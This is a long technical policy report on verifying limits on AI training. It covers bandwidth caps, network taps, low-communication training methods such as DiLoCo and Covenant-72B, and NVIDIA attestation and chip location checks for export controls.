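Besides the trusted server that checks incoming models, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest judging total traffic over a longer period or allowing rare bursts. Both are simple, but low-communication training also sends its data in rare bursts. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange for the 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB, about a ninth of what it takes to load Llama 2 70B. An exemption based on the size and frequency of bursts could therefore allow this training too.

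Lifting the cap only on incoming traffic would let ordinary loads through, but it would also leave a way to do reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer that uses 95% of its chips, under inspection, to generate and score answers, and the other 5%, in a hidden data center, to calculate the updates. The inspected chips need a new copy of the model after each round of updates, but that copy is incoming traffic, like an ordinary load, so the cap would not limit it.

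A strict cap would obstruct that plan. At 1 MB/s, each new copy of a 671-billion-parameter model would take more than 15 days to arrive. A generous exemption for loading would let the copies arrive quickly, whereas the trusted server could block them. The trusted server therefore protects the cap best of the three remedies, but the two sides would have to agree on a machine they both trust with valuable weights.

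### What four GPUs cannot settle

The text model ran entirely inside one server, so its 10 kB/s of traffic was mostly questions and answers and included none of the traffic that arises when several servers split one copy of a model between them. Production services such as DeepSeek's often split copies this way. The experiment could not test how well training can be told apart from inference by the traffic entering and leaving a pod large enough to hold a whole copy.

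Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other gaps in their tests. Their models were small enough for one or two GPUs and used few of the ways to divide work among chips. They did not account for the caches that production systems use to avoid repeating calculations. They also left out research experiments, which take up much of AI companies' computing time and may not look like normal training or inference.

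The forbidden runs were small too. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs is work that export-control designers want to leave alone, and it set off the alarm only because each "pod" had two chips. If each pod had been a rack of 72 chips, the same job would have sent nothing over the monitored link. The experiment is good evidence that traffic can reveal ordinary training across several pods, but not that it can reveal how large the training is.

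*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by Lucid Computing, which develops verification tools, estimates the bandwidth that a production rack of 72 GPUs would need to serve a model with six trillion parameters. Incoming text would need at most 5–6 MB/s, including encryption and web-protocol overhead, and requests full of images might need 30–60 MB/s. Lucid therefore proposes a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Per GPU, this is about 3.5 times as much as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s for a two-GPU server.

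To make up for the looser cap, Lucid would add a router that sends each request to a random pod. Pods could receive data only through this router, so a developer who split a model across pods could not reliably send one stage's results to the next. Lucid estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters would take at least 350 times as long as on an unrestricted cluster. If the operator could choose which pods sat behind which router, training might take only 25 times as long, so auditors would have to reshuffle the pods at random.

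These figures are weaker evidence than the Azure measurements because an AI model, Claude, generated the calculations and Lucid had not yet built the system. The design also places heavy demands on customers' software. For example, a model could no longer search the web or run code from inside its pod. A program outside the pod would have to do these tasks and send back the result as a new request.

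### Taking the cap out of the operator's hands

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's procedure, the verifier supplies the monitoring program and the prover installs it. The prover vouches that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. But the prover could change the program, edit its reports or run a second cable. The prototype monitored only the main network card and PCIe, so it would have missed traffic over a separate management network.

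If the verifier doesn't trust the operator, the traffic would need to be counted and limited by separate equipment that the operator cannot reprogram. Every cable leaving the pod would have to pass through this equipment, and the equipment would have to sign its readings, as a chip does in attestation. Inspectors would still need to look for extra cables and radios.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, built a prototype of one possible component in 2026. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit bandwidth for each tray, a removable server in a rack. A DPU is a network card with its own processors. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes software that runs on these processors and routes the server's traffic, so a DPU can enforce a limit without relying on the software that runs the AI model.

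Cloud companies already use this separation to protect themselves from customers. In a recent NVIDIA design, the DPU manages the network cards that carry traffic between GPUs, and customers who rent the server cannot bypass or change its rules. The cloud company still can, and it may be the prover in an export-control case or under a treaty. A verifier could therefore rely on a DPU only if someone other than the operator held the keys to its settings and the operator could not replace the card unnoticed.

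A limit on each tray also has to account for NVLink, which connects GPUs in different trays of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks without going through the DPUs. The GPUs in a rack could still train together at full speed while the DPUs limited their traffic to other racks.

Amodo's prototype seems to be an early step. According to *Fides*, an open-source verification project, Amodo graded work on "New TAP types & bandwidth limits" as not started in its status report. The grade may predate the prototype or refer to equipment ready for use. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on such technology. He acknowledges a commercial interest in more funding for it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a more optimistic assessment of the engineering, rating secure limiters down to 100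 kb/s as feasible with a year's notice.

Companies have their own reason to limit outgoing traffic. The weights of a frontier model fill hundreds of gigabytes, so slowing the traffic makes them harder to steal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such limits in its ASL-3 security measures, the protections it requires for certain more capable models. Equipment bought to prevent theft could give engineers experience with caps, but the operator would still control it.

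### Recognising workloads from telemetry

A bandwidth alarm checks one measurement against one threshold. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whose work Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe as a similar approach, classify what chips are doing from telemetry, the readings that computers produce about their own operation. A classifier that combines several of these readings might recognise even training that stays inside one pod. However, it can't slow the training down, and it depends just as much as the alarm does on readings that haven't been falsified.

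False alarms become a serious problem when forbidden runs are rare. The classifiers mentioned earlier were 95% accurate. If they mislabel 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of innocent ones, and 100 of 100,000 jobs are forbidden training, a classifier would correctly flag 95 of them, along with almost 5,000 innocent jobs. The verifier would need a second way to check all the flagged jobs, or a rule that only repeated or very large detections count.

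Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test telemetry and traffic limits together on two servers with eight H100s each. A separate module would sign readings of the servers' power use, and software would compare the readings with a declaration of the jobs the servers ran. The company aims to estimate computation from power to within 10% and to detect any network traffic above the approved level. A 10% error would be far too large for the estimate to verify a treaty on its own, since it could conceal the work of 10,000 chips in a data center of 100,000.

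The more valuable part of the plan is the adversarial testing, in which a government-funded research institute will attack the system with methods such as false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance and has agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The Azure experiment tried only one evasion method and did not attempt to falsify the monitoring. The project will last 18 months. Lucid acknowledges that extending the system from 16 GPUs to 100,000 is an unsolved problem.

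### Counting traffic and recording its content

A network tap collects much more evidence than a bandwidth cap. It copies the data on a cable without interrupting it, so a verifier can later examine its contents. A cap needs only the amount and timing of the traffic, so the operator could encrypt the data.

Taps can also protect privacy by storing fingerprints (hashes) of the data instead of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic, and the operator keeps the original data. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator cannot substitute other data because the hashes would not match.

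The auditor then repeats a sample of the work. If the operator declared that a certain model answered a question, separate machines run that model on the same question and compare the answers. Different machines can round numbers differently, which might make an honest operator look dishonest. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding.

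An auditor can catch a persistent cheat by repeating only a sample of the work. *Fides* simulated a device that hid one training step among its inference work in each reporting period. A sample from one period had about a 46% chance of revealing the hidden step, so the device had about a 0.2% chance of escaping detection over ten periods. The traces came from a program that imitated GPUs, so the result illustrates the probability calculation rather than performance in a data center.

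The cost of taps depends largely on where an operator places them. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. These links carry little traffic, and stock exchanges already use hardware that can process network data fast enough. Taps on the optical links between chips would cost roughly 0.2–1.5%. Copper links, which connect chips over short distances within a rack, are even harder to tap because the tap must read the signal and send it on again, while an optical fibre needs only a simple splitter. Cankaya expects such equipment to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

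Taps allow checks that a cap does not. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using them to verify that only approved models run and to identify each forward pass. They could also help detect training inside a single pod, because the training text has to enter the pod and the finished weights have to leave it. A cap could not distinguish those transfers from ordinary model loading, but an auditor who demanded the data behind the hashes could.

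Researchers disagree about how much of this detail a treaty would need. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse measures, such as total FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert AI development. Lucid accepts that taps with repeated calculations could give stronger guarantees, but objects that auditors would need their own GPUs and access to model weights or unencrypted customer data. Lucid would start with a cap and add the more intrusive checks later.

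Even a tap that records every message can miss information. Cankaya warns that an operator could hide signals in the timing of messages or in spare fields of the header, the addressing information attached to each message. A device that rewrites the headers and evens out the timing could remove most of these signals, but both sides would have to trust it. The operator could check the device by putting its own taps on the cables that carry data to the verifier.

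## Experiments in training with little communication

Most of the earlier calculations assume that pods exchange gradients at every training step. Since 2023, researchers have shown that separate groups of chips can train one model together while exchanging data hundreds of times less often. They mainly want to use chips scattered across many sites, but their results are also the main technical objection to bandwidth caps.

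### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the best-known of these methods. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training, and it works like this:

1. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each group calculates how far every parameter has moved since the last exchange.
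4. The groups average these changes. A second optimisation algorithm uses the average to update the shared model, and also carries on partly in the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every group copies the updated model and starts again.

Each exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange, because it includes one number per parameter. The saving comes from exchanging only once every 500 steps.

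The experiments used small models, with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups took a partly trained model of 150 million parameters and trained it for another 64,000 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation gave a slightly worse perplexity of 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication.

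Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding more groups soon helped little, however. Increasing the number of groups from eight to 64 took eight times as much computation but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Spreading out and compressing the exchange

The original method still sends data in large bursts, and the chips wait until each burst is over. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) changed the method so that groups of chips exchange a few layers of the model at a time, keep training while the data is in transit, and send each number with four bits.

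In the largest comparison, two groups trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens and exchanged each layer every 100 steps. They sent 11 TB between them, while ordinary training would have sent 400 times as much (4,418 TB). Both methods reached the same loss (prediction error). The low-communication model did slightly better on two question-answering tests and about two percentage points worse on a third. Over a 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) link, the run would take an estimated 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training.

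Sending a few layers at a time also cut peak traffic by a factor of eight. Such training would therefore be harder to detect with an alarm that relies on bursts of traffic, like the one in the four-GPU test.

Larger models do not necessarily need faster links. They have more parameters to exchange, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send them. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues of models with one billion to 100 billion parameters, the improved method needed links of 1–5 Gb/s to keep chips busy 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100–300 Gb/s.

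### What happens to quality

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training to DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps, on models of up to 10 billion parameters. With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model (35 million parameters), but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two groups, DiLoCo overtook ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters.

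The trend is less clear for the largest models. With four groups, the loss was about 0.3% higher than in ordinary training at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters, so the gap may have stopped shrinking. The results for 10 billion parameters cover at most four groups, while a large run under a cap might need more than a hundred.

A difference of 1% matters because loss falls slowly as developers add computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated from these results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) extends this pattern to 10,000 groups, which would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. By the same rule, 10,000 chips in racks of 72 would form 139 groups and need about 2.6 times as much.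 A cap that forces developers to use DiLoCo would therefore slow training, but by much less than the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

### Training over the internet

Several companies have used these methods to train models on computers connected only by the internet. The table compares three of their models with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data center. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) gave all four models the same tests in *Covenant-72B*, including MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The computation figures for Consilience and Llama 2 come from the usual formula.

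| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training computation (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

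Covenant-72B is the first of the models trained over the internet to come close to a data-center model of similar size. It beat Llama 2 on two of the seven tests and lost on the other five. The comparison is loose because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different text.

Up to 20 participants contributed to each round of the Covenant run, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 1/64 of its parameter changes, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saved the changes it had not sent and added them to later rounds. The compression made each exchange 146 times smaller than sending every change as a 32-bit number, or 73 times smaller than using 16-bit numbers.

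Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round in the Covenant run, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. However, 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, each participant would need 145 seconds to upload its share of about 2 GB, and up to ten minutes to download as much as 38 GB from the others. Either some links were faster, or part of the transfer took place while the chips were computing.

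In May 2026, Covenant-72B was still the largest published run of this type. It used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025. A single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs could do the same training in about 11 weeks without sending gradients outside the rack. The run therefore shows that low-communication training works at a useful scale, but not yet at the scale that a bandwidth cap between such racks is meant to prevent.

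Epoch AI calculates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks link speed probably won't prevent this, but volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

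That shortage of chips would not hold back a company or government that had already bought thousands of accelerators in capped pods. It would only have to solve the communication problem, which Epoch AI considers the easier of the two.

Large companies also train across several sites, but usually with much faster links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this corporate training from community projects on the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for 23 data centers that would exchange full gradients at every step over dedicated optical fibre, with each connection carrying about 750,000 GB/s. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, which could send only about 1,530 GB/s in total if each were capped at 1 GB/s. Such a cap would stop this kind of training, so the developer would have to switch to a method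 like DiLoCo.

### Caps when pods exchange data rarely

To include the time between exchanges, the earlier calculation needs one more term:

average rate = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step).

For a model with 671 billion parameters, two bytes per parameter, and an exchange every 500 ten-second steps, this gives 268 MB/s. That is about a quarter of the 1 GB/s in BIS's example, but 268 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. If the pods stopped computing during each exchange, a 1 GB/s cap would make the run 27% longer. If they kept computing, the cap might not slow the run at all.

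The table shows how much longer training would take with different methods. It counts only outgoing data and assumes that pods keep computing while they send it, which is the best case for the developer.

| Method | Data per exchange | Average rate needed | 1 GB/s cap | 1 MB/s cap | 125 kB/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 1,342 GB | 134 GB/s | 134 times | 134,000 times | 1.1 million times |
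| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 1,342 GB | 268 MB/s | No slowdown | 268 times | 2,100 times |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 336 GB | 67 MB/s | No slowdown | 67 times | 540 times |
| Every 500 steps, Covenant's compression | 18 GB | 3.7 MB/s | No slowdown | 3.7 times | 29 times |

The last row combines the longest interval in common use with the strongest compression, and the two may not work well together. Covenant exchanged data every 30 steps rather than every 500. With that interval and ten-second steps, a 1 MB/s cap would make training the 671-billion-parameter model 61 times slower. If the combination did work, a 60-day run would take about seven months under a 1 MB/s cap and almost five years under the 125 kB/s cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

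They set their cap by assuming that developers could reduce gradient traffic 10,000-fold. Covenant reduced it about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step, so their assumption still covers the largest published run. The combination in the last row would reduce it 36,500-fold, which is more than they assumed.

Limiting incoming data as well would make Covenant's method much less effective. Each participant downloads the updates from all the others, so with 139 pods, each would receive 138 times as much data as it sent. A server outside the pods could add up the updates and return only the total. But each pod sends changes to different parameters, so the total could include changes to most of the model and be almost as large as in the four-bit row. The developer would have to compress the total again, which might make the model worse.

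### Fitting the whole model into each pod

In DiLoCo, each group must hold a complete copy of the model. In the setup Douillard and colleagues describe, the parameters and the optimiser's records take up 12 bytes per parameter, and DiLoCo adds another eight. The host computer's memory can hold most of the extra data, but the original 12 bytes per parameter must still fit on the accelerators.

A model with 671 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 TB, which fits in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with about 21 TB. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 34 TB and would not fit. A pod of eight H100s has only 640 GB, enough for about 50 billion parameters before counting anything else. Using lower-precision numbers would reduce the memory needed, but pod size would still limit how large a model developers could train this way.

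Developers could split a larger model across several pods as a pipeline, but the pods would have to pass on results for every token instead of once every few hundred steps. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research compressed this traffic by a factor of up to 100 while training a model of eight billion parameters. In the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a capped set in the middle of the pipeline needed 88 GB/s. Compressing that by a factor of 100 would reduce it to 0.88 GB/s, just below BIS's example cap, but a cap of 1 MB/s would still slow the run by a factor of almost 900.

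### Whether tighter caps answer the objection

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Streaming DiLoCo as a reason to doubt fixed sets. It argues that limiting links will no longer delay frontier training much if developers can train comparable models with a hundredth of the bandwidth. It warns that developers could split a large run into parts that each obey the limit. It therefore recommends fixed sets only alongside rules that track or limit total computation.

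This is a strong argument against a cap of 1 GB/s, because several published methods could train within it. It is weaker against caps close to what inference needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that current low-communication training still looks different from inference, but they accept that better methods could eventually fit under their limit.

The Covenant run supports their reply. Each participant uploaded about 1.6 MB/s on average, while eight GPUs generating text at the rate Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume would need about 0.16 MB/s. But this tenfold difference leaves much less room to set a cap than the 90,000-fold difference for ordinary training. For the 671-billion-parameter model, the most compressed method in the table needs only 2.6 times as much bandwidth as a 72-GPU pod serving uncompressed text. If the pod compressed its text to one bit per token, the method would need about 40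 times as much bandwidth as the pod. A regulator who wanted a cap to block this kind of training but still allow text generation would therefore have to make customers compress their text, and the cap would leave little bandwidth for images.

Infrequent exchanges would also let small models train under a tight cap that still slows the largest ones considerably. With ordinary training, a cap of 125 kB/s makes even an eight-billion-parameter model impractical to train across pods. With Covenant's compression and an exchange every 500 ten-second steps, the same model would need only 44 kB/s and could train at full speed. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about three times as long as normal, and a 671-billion-parameter model 29 times as long. These estimates hold only if the methods work as well as the calculation assumes.

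### Rahman's simulation of hidden training

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer trying to avoid a proposed treaty's requirement to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer divides its chips among sites just below that size, connects them over the internet at 100 Mb/s, and trains for up to two years.

The simulation multiplies the raw computation by several efficiency factors:

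useful computation = raw computation × interval factor × compression factor × group factor.

Exchanging data infrequently wastes 2–10% of the computation, and compression wastes about 1%. The number of groups has the largest effect, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. If sites share a model as a pipeline, the simulation adds another factor for compressing the results they exchange. It also corrects separately for small sites, whose limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than is ideal.

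| Useful computation (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Ideal run of equal quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The developer could therefore pass the EU threshold with $31 million of hardware, about three times what a single cluster would cost. Much larger runs become expensive, and the models improve slowly. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one from an ideal run about a fifth of its size. Rahman notes that this correction is too large for moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to use.

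The larger results are also uncertain. The efficiency factors come mostly from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, and the simulation extrapolates them to up to 250 times more groups. It also assumes the developer has enough new text for the largest runs.

Rahman considers bandwidth caps ineffective, because a developer could buy faster internet connections and regulators couldn't inspect every broadband customer. That is a good objection to limiting the connections of hidden sites, but it doesn't apply to a cap inside the chips or around a registered pod. The simulation suggests that such a cap would work well if it were tight. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $13 million with links of 1 Gb/s, $31 million at 100 Mb/s, $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s (1.25 MB/s). Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that they consider much slower links than Rahman, who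 asks whether regulators can safely ignore chips with ordinary internet connections.

Detecting the simulated run from its traffic would be difficult. Each site needs less than 40 Mb/s, could encrypt everything it sends, and could vary the timing without slowing the chips. Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when developers divide the work among several cloud providers. Rahman favours tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and requiring registration of clusters with a lot of memory or a lot of computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be enough. The limit would work because each group normally has to hold a whole model, but it would also make those clusters less useful for serving large models.

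### Reinforcement learning

The earlier estimate for reinforcement learning assumed that pods stop generating answers while they wait for an update. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they continue with an older version of the model. Epoch AI reports that developers often let this version fall two to five updates behind.

A 1 GB/s cap is much less effective if pods can generate answers with a model that is a few updates old. Suppose a developer updates a 671-billion-parameter model every ten minutes. Sending it to a pod takes 22 minutes under this cap, so the pod receives roughly every second version and works with one that is between two and five updates old. It can still generate answers at full speed. If the chips that calculate the updates are all in one pod, no gradients have to cross a capped link. Under a 1 MB/s cap, each version would be over 2,000 updates old when it arrived.

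Prime Intellect has used the asynchronous method over the internet. More than 800 computers generated answers to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. They used four times as much computation as the machines that calculated the updates. A copy of the model takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a pod would receive it in about a minute under a 1 GB/s cap and in about 18 hours under a 1 MB/s cap.

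It is unclear how much of frontier training is now reinforcement learning. All the fine-tuning after the main run took only about 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 in 2024. Epoch AI expects much of the computation in very large future runs to go into reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, but gives no percentage. In May 2026, Rahman still described pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, as the phase that needs the most computation.

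A cap would still delay a run that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made up 90% of the run and continued at full speed, while the cap slowed the other 10% by a factor of 67, the whole run would take 7.6 times as long. The developer could avoid this delay by starting from an open-weight model that someone else had pretrained.

### Training a small part of the model

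LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights, also starts from an existing model. If it trains 1% of a 671-billion-parameter model, pods exchange 13 GB at a time. Doing this every 500 ten-second steps requires an average of 2.7 MB/s. Using four bits per number instead of 16 cuts this to 0.67 MB/s, so many pods could train together at full speed under a 1 MB/s cap. Covenant's compression would reduce it to about 37 kB/s, below even the 125 kB/s cap.

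The pods also need less memory, because the optimiser stores no data for weights that don't change. At two bytes per parameter, the fixed part of the model takes about 1.3 TB, a sixth of what full training needs.

Combining LoRA with reinforcement learning reduces traffic to the pods that generate answers, since they already hold the fixed part of the model and need only the trained part. At 1 MB/s, a new version would arrive in less than four hours, or about an hour with four-bit numbers, while a full copy would take more than 15 days. A cap would therefore do little to stop someone from adapting a powerful open-weight model, whether a small company is fine-tuning it for customers or a large developer is using thousands of chips to make it more capable.

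## Attestation in products on the market

Some training needs so little communication that a bandwidth cap would hardly slow it. To limit such training, a regulator would need reliable reports of what the chips are doing. NVIDIA already sells GPUs that sign reports about themselves, and on 30 November 2026 the company announced that some foreign customers would have to use its reporting tool for export checks. The signed reports cover a chip's identity and firmware, but not how much work it has done or which other chips it has worked with.

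### Confidential computing, from one GPU to a rack

A company that rents GPUs may worry that the cloud operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, could copy its data or model. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, available since the H100, runs the customer's program in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor whose code and data the operator cannot read or alter in normal use. The customer can check the GPU's attestation report before sending the GPU anything valuable.

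The protected area begins on the server's CPU and extends to the GPU. The H100 has fused keys and secure boot, and the protected area on the CPU verifies the H100's attestation report, as Ansari describes.

NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks the report by comparing the GPU's signed measurements with reference values, then returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA generates these values when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware, so the same company makes the chip, defines the correct result and does the checking. Customers who want another company to check can use Intel's Trust Authority, but any verifier still depends on NVIDIA's keys and list of approved firmware.

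Confidential Computing on the H100 originally worked with only one GPU at a time, so it was of little use for frontier training. In April 2026, Ansari still called this its central limitation, citing older sources. Intel's documentation now lists single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the newer B200. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented its Vera Rubin rack as its first product to extend Confidential Computing to all 72 GPUs and the NVLink connections between them.

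Attesting GPUs together could help show which ones share a job, but only within the protected group. Valid reports from 100 racks would still not show whether the racks were training one model together or 100 separate models.

### AMD, Google and open designs

AMD's processors offer a similar protection, SEV-SNP, for whole virtual machines (software computers that share one physical server). Ansari considers it less relevant to frontier AI because its attestation mainly covers the CPU. A verifier could confirm that a server had started correctly but learn nothing about its accelerators.

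Google uses security hardware to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to CNAS (2024). This shows that a company can run such checks across its own data centers, but in that case the owner and the verifier want the same result.

Outsiders usually can't examine the design of a commercial root of trust, so a foreign government would have to take the manufacturer's word that it contained no hidden functions. OpenTitan and Caliptra, however, publish their designs. Google helped start OpenTitan, which can serve as a separate security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, a block that manufacturers build into larger processors. Ansari notes that the designers of FlexHEG, the proposed processor that would supervise an accelerator, recommend these designs so that the public can audit how the processor checks the rules.

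A published design doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it, so a suspicious government would still want to take samples apart. Engineers would also have to add meters for operations and traffic.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free tool for managing data centers, and it is now generally available. The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends NVIDIA's cloud service readings such as power use, temperature, utilization and errors, along with data on NVLink and the network. The agent can't change the GPU's settings.

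On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the Fleet Intelligence agent also collects signed measurements, which NVIDIA's attestation service checks daily or on demand. On the H100 and other GPUs of its generation, the agent provides monitoring but not attestation, even though Intel's service can attest the H100. The operator of a data center full of H100s could therefore enrol every chip in Fleet Intelligence without providing any signed reports.

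NVIDIA describes signatures for the integrity measurements but not for the other readings. The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, and NVIDIA called the telemetry "customer managed and customizable" when it announced the tool. This arrangement works for an owner who wants to find faulty chips, but a regulator could not rely on utilisation or traffic figures that the owner might have edited.

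NVIDIA has gradually made this voluntary tool a requirement for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

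On 30 November, NVIDIA went further and announced that it will require "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool will let them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

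NVIDIA's control over supply may matter more than formal penalties. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. For comparison, Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 high-performance GPUs into China in 2024. Smuggled chips are the least likely to be enrolled. The shell company in Malaysia that bought 2,400 chips from a reseller might not count as a neocloud.

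NVIDIA could look for chips that were sold but never enrolled by comparing its enrollment list with its sales records. A chip missing from the list might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or waiting for a building to open, so someone would have to go and check.

### Measuring location by signal delay

Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location that the operator enters when enrolling them. This helps with inventory, but a regulator needs a measured location because the operator could enter a false one.

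Signal delay offers one. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × (measured delay − signing time) ÷ 2.

Each millisecond of travel time adds 150 km to this limit. Suppose a chip that should be in Singapore takes 12 milliseconds to answer a landmark there, including two to sign the reply. That leaves 10 milliseconds of travel time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or further north.

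A slow reply is much less informative about a chip's location. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and busy equipment adds more delay. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds through a congested network could come from a chip in Singapore or one in southern China. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. The chip's owner can add delay but can't reduce the time the signal needs to travel.

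Accuracy therefore matters more in some places than in others. The Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond, excluding signing time, to rule out China. Around Singapore, the verifier has more than ten times as long. More landmarks improve accuracy because each one limits how far away the chip can be, and the chip must lie within all of those limits. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

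GPS is more precise than delay measurements, but its signals are easy to fake. They are also too weak to pass through the walls of a data center, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that delay measurements would be harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls.

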